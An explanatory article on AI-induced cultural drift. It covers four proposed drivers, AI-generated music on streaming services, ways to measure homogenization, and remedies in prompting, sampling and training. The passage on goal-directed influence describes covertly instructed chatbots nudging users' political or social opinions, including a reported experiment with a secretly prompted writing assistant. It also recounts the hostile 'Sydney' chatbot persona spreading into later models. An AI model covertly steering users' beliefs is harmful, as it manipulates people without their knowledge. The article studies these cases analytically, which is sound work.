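# Matching remedies to the drivers of AI-induced cultural drift

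## What AI-induced cultural drift is, and its four drivers

AI-induced cultural drift is a lasting change in how common different ideas, styles, practices and values are, caused by AI systems that produce, rank or pass on culture. Language models, which learn to write from large collections of text, now draft emails, essays and fiction, and recommender systems pick the next song or video. Some of what these systems write or promote ends up in their successors' training data. Some researchers think culture could in this way come to suit these systems more than the people who live in it, while others doubt that the measurements so far show as much as claimed.

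Drift can have more than one cause, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. Telling the causes apart requires a rough account of how culture changes.

### Culture as variants that people copy and select

Researchers who study cultural evolution use the term "cultural variant" for something people can copy, such as a recipe, a turn of phrase or a moral rule, which can therefore spread or die out. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) defines culture as any socially transmitted information that can affect behaviour. Culture evolves because it has variation, transmission and selection, the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. For example, cooks in a village bake bread in slightly different ways, guests ask for the version they liked, and after some years one version becomes the local bread without anyone planning it. Unlike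 genes, which come from parents, a recipe can be learned from anyone. Cooks also often improve recipes on purpose, while genetic selection is typically blind.

That second difference underlies an old objection. According to *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012), people change ideas on purpose as they think them through, and these changes swamp the random copying errors that a Darwinian account needs, so a theory of selected variants has to treat people as passive imitators. The objection is fair, but AI could still cause drift either by selecting variants, as when a ranker buries a paragraph, or by transforming them, as when a chatbot rewrites it. The anthropologist Dan Sperber, cited in *Technohybridism* (2026), argued that variants converge on "attractors" when the people who pass them on keep changing them in the same way. A single chatbot that rewrites millions of people's prose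 could have the same effect.

AI systems already play a part in all three of Lewontin's conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarizes 2023 work by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues: recommenders reshape whom and what people learn from, chatbots pass culture on, and generative systems add new variants, from game strategies to scientific results.

### Why human hosts mattered

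*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for worry. It describes how people might gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by machines. Its argument about culture starts from the observation that a cultural variant can spread without being good for people. Some variants spread because they help whoever adopts them, while others exploit psychological weaknesses or coerce people into taking part.

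Both kinds, however, have always needed human hosts. Useful crafts and institutions spread with the communities they helped prosper, and a practice that ruined its community tended to vanish when that community lost out to others. This limited how harmful a culture could become, though Kulveit and colleagues concede that the limit was imperfect. People also steered culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and moderation. The printing press and the video camera changed how culture travelled and how people made it, but both still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thinking in every role it plays in cultural evolution. If machines come to write a variant, pass it on and choose it over its rivals, its survival no longer depends on any human community doing well, and the old limit weakens.

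People would have reasons to let this happen. AI systems can offer patience and affection that are scarce among humans, and they make stories and pictures cheaply and to individual taste. Once people conduct much of their social life through these systems, those who stay away are at a disadvantage.

The paper distinguishes two ways culture could then go wrong. One is a change in selection, where variants spread because they are easy for AI systems to process and reproduce, or because they benefit AI systems. The other is a change in speed, where human taste still decides what spreads, but machines generate and test so many variants that they find the addictive or inflammatory ones before people have built up any resistance. Slowing the process gives people time to adapt but does not change which variants are favored, so a remedy for one problem does not fix the other. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo,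 2026) adds a third element, the bias that models inherit from training data dominated by some languages, regions and groups.

Kulveit and colleagues give one real example of changed selection. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to show a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1. Sydney is an example of a variant that machines reproduce easily, but it is a weak test of the argument, since people fascinated by Sydney did most of the early spreading, and Kulveit and colleagues call the actual harm small.

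The rest of the argument is conditional, and its strength depends on how far AI replaces people. As long as people do most of the reading, paying and choosing, culture still depends on human hosts to some degree. In a milder scenario, human culture flourishes as never before but becomes marginal, as has happened to some Indigenous cultures in North America, and the authors say this would not be obviously bad in itself. But they insist that making each AI system faithful to its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the loss.

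### Four drivers

The disempowerment argument explains why drift might end badly, but not what drives it in a particular case. Sorting cases by what would have to change for the drift to stop gives four drivers. This division is an analytic tool, not an established taxonomy. Sahoo, for instance, sorts by the human role that AI displaces (making culture, selecting it, or being the partner in conversation). That is a good way to list what people might lose, but it is less useful for choosing a remedy, because a songwriter can lose work to a machine through any of the four drivers.

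*Shared model biases* are tendencies, common to many AI models, that push their outputs in the same direction. Stock phrases are a familiar example. *Antislop* (2025) compared how often 67 models use particular words and phrases with how often people do. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words in 98.5% of the models, and some form of "voice barely a whisper" was among the 40 most overused three-word patterns in 68.7%. Models also share plot turns. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that the most common mid-story turn in Spanish appeared in the output of all 20 models, and the most common one in French appeared in 19 of 20. Stopping this drift would require changing the current models or making them differ from one another.

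It is less settled how alike models are in their ideas than in their phrasing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor involving time, their answers fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and a nearly identical prompt. They found that 80.5% of 750 answers used a river, while the rest used a wide range of rarer images, including pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Most people might choose a river too, but as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, nobody had asked a matched group of people for the same metaphor.

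*Blind selection* occurs when automated systems rank, copy and retrain in ways that favour some content, though nobody intends the result. Suppose a video app suggests a clip to a million people, and many watch it because the app suggested it. The next version of the ranker trains on those views as if they showed what people like, and suggests the clip more widely. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) described this loop. Each turn made users' behaviour more alike, and the users who benefited least from the system tended to be those it homogenized most. A remedy would have to change the data the system learns from or the rule by which it learns.

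*Commercial pressure* causes drift when firms earn more from some cultural content or product designs than from others, whether or not these benefit people. For example, advertisers pay a social media company for its users' attention. If angry posts keep people scrolling longer, a feed that shows more of them does better in the company's tests, and the company keeps it, even if nobody there wants an angrier public. The drift stops when the company's income depends on something else or when a rule bans the profitable design.

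The last driver is *goal-directed influence*, in which an AI system, or a person acting through it, pushes culture toward a chosen end. For example, a chatbot's operator might write in its hidden instructions that one party's position on immigration is the reasonable one. Each user who asks about immigration would get a slight, friendly nudge toward that position, and no two users would see the same text. A remedy has to remove the operator's aim or the means of pursuing it. Making the chatbot's prose less repetitive, or funding it through subscriptions instead of advertising, would not help.

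Some cases belong under two of the drivers. Commercial pressure often works through blind selection, since the feed in the example above is an automated ranker that also makes money. The two can be separated by asking whether the drift would continue without the money. A public library's recommender trained on its own past suggestions would still drift toward the books it had already recommended. An operator who instructs a chatbot to praise the operator's own products has both a commercial motive and a deliberate aim, so there are two good ways to stop it. Biases can also begin as selection, when a phrase that an earlier model overused gets into the next model's training text and becomes a habit the new model shares with others.

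### All four at once: AI-generated music

In music streaming, the drivers operate at the same time. The French service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, written for the company's newsroom. In April 2025 the figure was about 20,000 a day.

The tracks lean in a common direction. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) tested two music generators, Mureka and Suno, on regional genres. For five of six genres Mureka's versions resembled pop and rock more closely than the real recordings did, and Suno's attempts at opera and at ghazal, a sung form of South Asian poetry, were closer to actual pop than to actual opera or ghazal. Recommenders can then add to the effect, because, as *Who Gets Heard?* (2025) notes, they reinforce exposure to music that listeners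 already find familiar. A ghazal that sounds like pop has an advantage with such a ranker over one that does not. (Deezer now keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations.)

Royalty fraud is a simpler explanation for most of the uploading. Streaming services pay royalties from a finite pool, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), so anyone who generates tracks in bulk and uses bots to play them can take money that would have gone to musicians. Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent.

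In November 2025 an AI-generated Dutch song against asylum centres reached the top of Spotify's global viral chart, according to the Guardian article *Three AI-generated songs top Spotify and Billboard charts* (Down, 2025). The lyrics complain of "people who don't belong here", as quoted in NL Times' *Dutch extreme right anti-refugee anthem removed from Spotify, YouTube*. Large numbers of listeners played a rival protest song to push it out of the charts, according to a newspaper headline in the OECD's *AI-Generated Anti-Asylum Song Sparks Outcry in the Netherlands* (2025).

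A royalty rule that made bot plays worthless would remove the main reason for the bulk uploads, but the generated ghazal would still sound like pop. Better generators would fix the ghazal but not the fraud, and neither change would have affected the asylum song.

It is doubtful that any of this has changed musical culture yet. AI tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and if the highest fraud estimate for 2025 still held, genuine listening to them would be less than half a percent of all streams. However, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. One track is little exposure, and people who switch services may not be typical listeners. Still, far more people seem to have been exposed to AI music than realize it, since 74% of streaming users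 in the accompanying eight-country survey thought they had no AI tracks in their playlists.

### Ordinary change and useful convergence

Culture changes all the time without AI. The linguist Rudi Keller described language change as an invisible-hand process, in which people who only mean to make themselves understood alter the language together without intending to. A change counts as AI-induced drift only if it lasts, affects what is common in a culture, and has AI systems as a cause, though not necessarily the only one. New slang, a revived fashion or a fading dialect is therefore not by itself a sign of drift, and neither is a song that goes viral for a week or a novelist's use of a chatbot. *Technohybridism* treats machine-written text as one more input to language change, whose contribution has to be separated from the change that would have happened anyway. Drift can also run in more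 than one direction. Models that write alike may make culture more uniform, while feeds that differ for every user may leave people with less in common.

Some convergence is welcome, such as Go players taking up strategies that machines found first. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, 2025) studied when such discoveries last, using a simulation and an experiment in which people passed strategies on to one another. Human groups could learn, pass on and keep a machine's strategy under certain conditions, including that the strategy was not too hard to teach and that people could recognize its advantage. Whether people can recognize the advantage is a reasonable first test of whether convergence is useful. Go players who adopt a better opening can see the gain, and they are free to drop the opening if it stops winning.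 It is hard to say what any reader gains when everyone's love stories contain the same barely audible whisper. The harm to readers may be trivial, but the harm to a regional musical tradition would not be if its younger listeners mostly heard the version closest to pop.

The test is weak because culture shapes the preferences by which people judge it. Sahoo concludes that drift hides cultural loss, because people whose tastes have changed will not miss what they no longer want. Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty but think people can still compare how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. The Deezer survey suggests that the loss is at most partly hidden so far, since 67% of respondents thought AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music and 54% expected more generic-sounding songs. But in the previous year's survey, 97% of people could not tell two AI songs from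 a real one. Somebody still has to decide which changes count as losses, and if a government decided for everyone, many people would fear its power over culture more than the drift.

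## How to tell which driver is at work

If the songs on a streaming service start to sound more alike, any of the four drivers could be responsible, and so could a change in taste that has nothing to do with AI. Telling these causes apart takes two steps. The first is to measure the change and compare it with a baseline, the value expected if the suspected driver were absent. The second is to change one part of the system at a time and see whether the drift shrinks.

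*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) applies the second step to a four-stage writing process. In one version of the experiment, AI agents plan, write, review and revise a story. In each of four other versions, a person takes over one of those stages. If the stories differ by more than chance when a person does the planning, the planning stage caused the difference.

### Measuring the change

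Average pairwise similarity is a common measure of homogenization. A program turns each text, song or picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two items is usually the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and close to 0 when the items are unrelated. If the average over all pairs rises, the items in the group have become more alike.

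The items have to be comparable, however. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, found that similarity scores for descriptions of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and of 500 tokens measure different things. It also matters whether the scores measure vocabulary or meaning, because a model can use a broad vocabulary and still convey much the same meaning every time (Rios-Sialer 2026, *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*). Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, propose that AI has this effect on people's writing, and they tested the idea on personal statements by 372,793 college applicants. If they are right, counting only words would show a gain in diversity while the ideas converged.

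Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two distributions, such as each genre's share of listening last year and this year. It averages the two years' shares into a midpoint, measures how poorly that midpoint predicts each year's shares, and averages the two errors. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and reaches its maximum if the two years have no genre in common. A high value shows that the mix changed but not that it narrowed. If every jazz listener switched to folk and every folk listener to jazz, the divergence could be large while variety stayed the same.

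Variety itself is easier to read from the effective number, the number of equally common types that would be as diverse as the unequal mix people actually listen to. If pᵢ is the share of type i, then

effective number = exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

H is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when the type of a randomly picked item is harder to guess. If four genres each get a quarter of the listening, the effective number is 4. If one gets 85% and the others get 5% each, it drops to about 1.8, although all four genres still exist. The measure's weakness is that it depends on how the types are defined. If all ghazals count as one type, the effective number will not fall when ghazals start to sound like pop.

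These numbers mean little without a baseline, and measuring diversity only once can mislead. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) compared human-only, AI-only and mixed networks as they produced stories over many rounds. The AI-only network had the highest average diversity, 0.880 against 0.823 for the human-only network. But its diversity fell by 0.034 over the experiment, while the mixed network's rose by 0.098 and ended highest. Human groups also lose variety through conformity, though more slowly, according to the review *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026). An AI system that loses some variety over time should therefore be compared with people doing the same task, a comparison critics found missing from the Artificial Hivemind study.

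### Four substitutions

Once there is a change to explain, each driver suggests a different part of the system to replace.

| What to change | Driver under test | If the drift shrinks | If the drift stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, for one of different origin | Shared model biases | The old model's habits contributed | Both models share the bias, or the model is not the cause |
| Automated ranking, for random order or human choice | Blind selection | Ranking contributed, whatever the reason for it | The narrowing happens before ranking, or people now choose narrowly themselves |
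| What the system or its users earn rewards for | Commercial pressure | Rewards affect the drift | The drift does not need the old reward |
| Who sets the instructions and training data | Goal-directed influence | Those choices contributed, deliberately or not | The cause lies elsewhere, or the aim is already built into the model |

If switching to a new model changes nothing, the models' training could still be the driver, because the new model may have learned from nearly the same text even if it comes from another company. Emily Wenger, a computer scientist at Duke University, told PsyPost that most of today's models are "all trained on roughly the same data". She and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, and the models' answers were more alike than the people's. When two models give the same result, the next step is to replace the model with people or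 with a deliberately varied source of suggestions. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) reports that writers who could use plots from ten different AI personas produced stories about as diverse as those of writers without AI. This suggests that AI help need not narrow a group's stories if the help itself varies.

Another clue is whether the narrowing occurs within each person's work or only across people. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes a study in which each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with another tool, but the group's ideas as a whole covered a narrower range with ChatGPT. This pattern is more likely if everyone draws on the same source than if AI makes people less inventive.

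Replacing the ranker with a random order shows people more tracks they dislike, so some of them leave, and those who stay may have unusually broad taste. Variety then seems to recover when only the audience has changed. Assigning users to the two rankings at random and tracking who leaves makes this mistake less likely. A short test will also understate how much the old ranker mattered if musicians have spent years making what it promoted, because a neutral ranker can only choose among those songs. Human curators aren't neutral either, since they follow charts and one another. Even a clear recovery doesn't show why the ranker favoured what it did. The company may have tuned it for advertising revenue, so the reward should be tested separately.

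Nathaniel Jo and Manish Raghavan of MIT changed only the reward in a study described by Lee (2026) in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*. They paid some writers for quality and others for being different from everyone else. Both groups could use AI. The writers paid for difference produced more varied texts as a group without using AI less. They copied fewer of its sentences and used it more selectively, to expand ideas and correct drafts.

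A bonus for originality can offset a bias that comes from the model, so if the bonus reduces sameness, that doesn't show that a bad reward caused it. A test for commercial pressure has to remove the profitable target without adding a reward for variety. For instance, a video app could give a random group of users a feed tuned to what they later say was worth watching, instead of what kept them watching longest.

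The clearest evidence of goal-directed influence is drift that changes direction when the AI's instructions do. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026) reports an experiment, described by Mor Naaman of Cornell University, in which researchers secretly prompted an AI writing assistant to be for or against social media. The assistant affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey some weeks later. In a real case, the researcher would need access to the hidden instructions, or at least a way to run the same model without them.

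Instructions can also have effects that nobody intended. An operator who asks a chatbot to be friendly and concise may make a million emails sound the same without caring how emails sound. Showing that the operator intended an effect requires further evidence, such as internal documents or a pattern of output that favours the operator's interests across many topics. Removing the instructions may also leave the influence in place if someone chose the training data for the same purpose.

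### A hypothetical platform

Suppose that a music platform's effective number of genres falls from 40 to 28 after it introduces an AI song generator and a new ranker. The numbers are invented. The platform assigns listeners at random to four versions of the service:

| Version | Effective number of genres | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Current service | 28 | – |
| Neutral ranking only | 35 | 7 |
| More varied generator only | 32 | 4 |
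| Both | 40 | 12 |

The two changes restore 7 and 4 separately, for a total of 11, but 12 when made together. The extra 1 comes from their interaction, since neutral ranking helps slightly more when the pool of songs is more varied. If the platform can make only one change, it should change the ranking.

The remaining 1 deserves little weight, because it could be noise and it depends on the scale. Neutral ranking multiplies the effective number by 1.25 (35/28), and the varied generator multiplies it by about 1.14 (32/28). Multiplying 28 by both ratios gives exactly 40, so there is no interaction in proportional terms. For the same reason, it would be wrong to say that ranking caused exactly 7/12 of the decline. Switching to neutral ranking restores 7 if done before switching the generator, but 8 if done after.

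Reaching 40 again does not prove that the ranker and the generator caused the whole fall, either. Listeners may already have been losing interest in some genres, so that the number would have dropped to 36 without any AI. The two changes would then have reversed the AI's effect and also added some variety that listeners had been giving up anyway. Ruling this out requires a baseline, such as a similar platform that introduced neither system.

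### What existing studies can isolate

No platform is known to have published this full experiment, but three lines of research show that drift is measurable. The broadest is a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, which pools 61 results from 19 studies. Each study compared people working with generative AI to people working alone, and measured how similar their ideas, designs or texts were, mostly with embeddings and sometimes with human raters. AI made the work more alike. A companion conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small average effect of d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random similarity score from the AI group would be higher than one from the group without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

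The effect was stronger when people solved a specific problem, such as improving public transport, than when they did open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. It also appeared in comparisons of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and in tasks people did after they stopped using AI. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that few studies covered either point, so both are tentative.

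The laboratory studies are good evidence that AI help itself can cause homogenization, because they produce it without a commercial feed or a retraining loop. They are weaker evidence about shared model biases. Psychologists have long known that people who see an example tend to stay close to it, and de Rooij and Biskjaer compare their result to this fixation effect. Participants' work might also converge if a human adviser gave them all the same suggestion. An experiment in which everyone uses the same chatbot also cannot show whether a choice of several would help.

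*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) comes closer to isolating the model's effect. It combines an experiment with records of real writing: 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from the site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer-science preprints. The researchers calculated how much the texts varied in complexity each month from January 2018. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, this variance trended downward in all three collections compared with the earlier trend.

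Variance in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT and fell nearly three times as fast afterwards, so anyone who simply compared the periods before and after would have blamed AI for the whole decline. The link to actual AI use is less secure. Sourati and colleagues estimated the share of texts written by AI and tested whether a rise in that share predicted lower variance later. It did for the abstracts after five months and for the Reddit stories after 20 months, but not for Patch. Twenty months is a long delay in a record that ends only two years after the launch. Variance in Patch dropped sharply at the launch itself, which seems too early for many local reporters to have changed how they wrote.

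The records also do not show which driver is at work. A Reddit author may have used a chatbot, imitated someone who did, or written what the forum's voting system rewards. In the experiment, Sourati and colleagues removed most of these possibilities by having three models from different companies rewrite 2,000 stories and abstracts from before ChatGPT. The main results cover twelve combinations of model, type of text and instruction. The variance fell significantly in ten of these, by between roughly a fifth and a half, while the meaning stayed almost the same. When Llama 3 corrected only the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, however, their variance rose by about 23%.

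This is a model substitution, and since three companies' models mostly pushed in the same direction, it supports shared model biases. Nobody was ranking or selling the results. The design lacks a human copy-editor, though, who might also have made the texts more alike. (Sourati and colleagues did not preregister the studies, so they could have settled on their measures after seeing the data.)

The rewriting also had a political slant. After a model rewrote a text, software that predicts an author's traits was more likely to classify the author as a Democrat, even when the author was a Republican. All three models showed this slant under neutral instructions such as "rephrase", so a shared bias is a more likely explanation than deliberate influence. The companies could still have made similar choices on purpose when they trained their models.

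Hintze and colleagues ran a loop with no people in it. One model drew a picture from a written prompt, a second described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They did 700 runs of 100 rounds each, using 100 very different starting prompts at seven settings of randomness. A prompt about a prime minister trying to sell a fragile peace deal led first to people reading in a library and finally to a luxurious red room. The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors.

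No customer paid for these pictures, no model was retrained on them, and nobody was trying to get lighthouses. The computer scientist Ahmed Elgammal points out that the convergence came before any retraining, which could only add to it. So convergence doesn't require commercial pressure or deliberate influence while the loop is running. Both may have acted earlier, through the training data. Hintze and colleagues suspect that it overrepresents stock photography and tourist pictures, which people take and sell because others like them.

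The loop does not separate the two remaining drivers, since each round combines a model's habits with automated copying. Swapping models helps a little to separate them. Hintze and colleagues paired each of four picture generators with each of four describing models. The choice of describing model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per round, and the choice of picture generator explained 0.2%. But those figures concern the speed of the drift, and every combination still ended in clusters of similar pictures. The researchers also asked for descriptions in "vivid, artistic terms", which may itself favour storms and cathedrals.

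People might converge in such a loop too. Experiments since the 1930s have shown that stories passed from person to person drift toward what the tellers already expect, and Elgammal notes that human captions also lose details. Comparing the AI loop with a matching chain of human artists and describers would show how much of the convergence is specific to AI.

### When people react against AI style

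A reasonable objection is that people notice AI style and turn away from it. 刘 reports that more and more people avoid words that sound like AI, and cites the anthropologist Alberto Acerbi, who observes that new small-scale cultures kept appearing under globalization even as the number of languages fell. *Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) reports that, on a measure based on how predictable text is to a language model, social media posts moved 23% toward AI patterns in early 2023 and formal writing moved 15%. By 2024, the measure had dropped 18% below its peak for social media and 12% for formal writing, which the paper interprets as active avoidance.

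Such reversals may also come from changes in the models themselves. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction. Of 17 words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "intricate", 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024, and seven of those 11 had fallen below their earlier level by 2026. The paper suggests that newer models stopped using certain words. It considers it less likely that writers were avoiding them, because other AI-typical words did not retreat. The denser word choice and wider vocabulary that had arrived with AI also stayed. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) accepts that some researchers avoid telltale words, but finds that "is" and "are" kept getting rarer in abstracts, a change few writers would notice.

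Having an older and a newer model edit the same drafts could decide between the two accounts. If only the older model inserts "delve", the word's decline is weak evidence of human resistance. Until someone runs this test, it is safer to measure features that writers do not watch for.

Reactions also distort the most obvious comparison, between people who use AI and people who do not. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the Sourati study, told Axios for *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that even non-users start to write like language models because they want to sound as authoritative. If so, the comparison understates the drift, though it would overstate it if non-users instead tried to sound more human. Using texts from before November 2022 as the baseline avoids both problems, provided that the researcher accounts for trends already under way.

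## Making a model's output more varied and easier to steer

The rewriting experiment by Sourati and colleagues suggests that the models themselves cause at least some of the homogenization, so both users and developers can act on it. Users can reword their prompts with little effort. Developers can change how the model picks words, force it to keep certain expressions or retrain it, which takes far more resources.

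Besides variety, the other aim is steerability, which is how faithfully a model takes on a perspective or style when asked to. A Nigerian office worker who asks a chatbot to tidy an email needs a single version that still sounds like her. A remedy that makes output more varied may not help with that.

### Why preference training narrows output

Developers usually build a chatbot in three stages. They train a model to predict text from a huge collection, fine-tune it on example answers, and finally adjust it toward the answers people prefer when they compare two. This last stage is called preference training. Its best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses a second model to score answers, and direct preference optimization, which learns directly from the comparisons.

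Much of the narrowing seems to happen during preference training, the last stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu, who found that fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity while direct preference optimization reduced it. After preference training, for 40 to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness, all the answers meant the same thing. Nothing is lost when a question has one right answer, but the same training also shapes how a model writes stories.

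One reason is that the people comparing answers tend to favour typical, familiar text even when two answers are equally correct. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more of their judgments does not remove this bias.

Another reason is the mathematics of the training, as *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains. Preference training looks for the model that maximizes

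expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model).

The reference model is the version from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose that 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the reference model gives each equally often. The standard way of turning comparisons into rewards gives A a reward that is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, the odds of A over B become (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model then gives A about 98% of the time, even though every rater answered honestly and the training worked as designed.

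Particular clichés can come from a fairly small set of training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the sampler

The easiest remedies to apply leave the model unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one called verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers at once and a probability for each. For example, a program asks for five jokes about coffee instead of one, then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Asking for five makes the model go beyond the most typical joke, which it tends to give when asked for only one.

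Plainer formatting can help too. Chat programs wrap each message in a template that marks whose turn it is. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that removing such structure generally made the output more diverse.

A model gives every possible next token a probability, and sampling settings affect how the program picks one. The temperature setting flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the pick. A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable even where only one continuation makes sense, so the text soon becomes incoherent. Min-p sampling is meant to prevent this by discarding any token whose probability is below some fraction, say a tenth, of that of the most likely token.

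Anyone with access to a model's parameters can also adjust it without full retraining. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models on a task that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. Editing the parameters lowered that share by 10.2 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points for activation steering, which changes the model's internal state while it generates text. The parameter edit also raised the entropy of the vocabulary by 0.59, which means the effective number of words rose by about 80%. However, listing unrelated words is a narrow test of creativity.

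### Keeping a writer's own expressions

Constrained decoding restricts what the model may write. A program can use it to protect a writer's style by marking certain expressions in the original text and forcing the model to copy them.

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, compared this with simply asking the model. They gave 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, most of them in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, to five small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) and checked which of 108 regional expressions remained in the output. In one case, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" became "Please complete the task & respond promptly", which keeps the meaning but loses the deference of the Indian original.

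The models erased 10.26% of these markers on average across three prompts. They erased 11.56% when told only to make the text more professional and grammatical, and 8.21%, or 29% less, when told to preserve the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions. Constrained decoding cut erasure by 47%, but Navneet and colleagues tested it on only 200 texts. Generating five versions and keeping the one that best preserved both meaning and markers cut erasure by 31%.

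The reductions are more informative than the levels. In a separate count from the same study, the models erased 53.1% of all markers under the default prompt, and 71.5% of those that express politeness or social position. Including texts without markers in the average could explain the gap, since the corpus has only 624 markers in 1,490 texts, but the study's definition excludes such texts.

A model can keep a word but change its function. In one model, the preservation prompt raised "false preservation" from 8% to 23%, as when "kindly" stayed in the email but expressed ordinary politeness instead of respect for a superior. Forced copying has the same weakness, and it protects only expressions that someone has listed. No speakers of the three varieties judged the results, so it is unclear how much of their own voice they would have recognized.

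### Is retraining necessary?

*Artificial Hivemind* presents the main evidence that changes to prompts and samplers are not enough. In it, 25 models answered 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models' answers were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Min-p sampling removed some near-duplicates, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

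In the wording Schaeffer and colleagues quote, the paper concluded that more general solutions were needed in training. What appears to be a later version calls training "another crucial component", a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

Schaeffer and colleagues first object to the baseline of 0.11, the median similarity between answers to unrelated questions. Such answers, like a blurb for an invented religion and an essay on doubling the oxygen in the air, would have little in common whoever wrote them, which makes a similarity of 0.8 look alarming by comparison. They instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some homogenization remains under the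 stricter baseline, though less than the first comparison suggested.

They also point out that one sampler's failure is weak evidence about other remedies, especially since a reanalysis of min-p's own human evaluations shows no gain in diversity. To test prompting, they chose five rewordings in advance and tried them on 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective one cast the model as a poet known for startling images. It raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, roughly the number of independent directions in which they differ, from 43.7 to 120.2.

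However, the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings, but the share of all answers it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of the new variety may just be obscurity, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were good.

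How much prompting can achieve depends partly on whether models can already produce the rarer ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that they can, since the default prompt produced many metaphors besides the river. But most of the rare metaphors came from answers that listed several, and five of the 15 models wrote most of those lists. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86.

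So prompting is worth trying right away, but it may not be enough. Comparing prompting and retraining on the same models, with people judging the ideas, would settle the dispute, but neither paper reports such an experiment.

### Rewarding variety during training

*Artificial Hivemind* did not test whether retraining works. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their method, DARLING, adds a diversity objective, a term in the training target that rewards variety.

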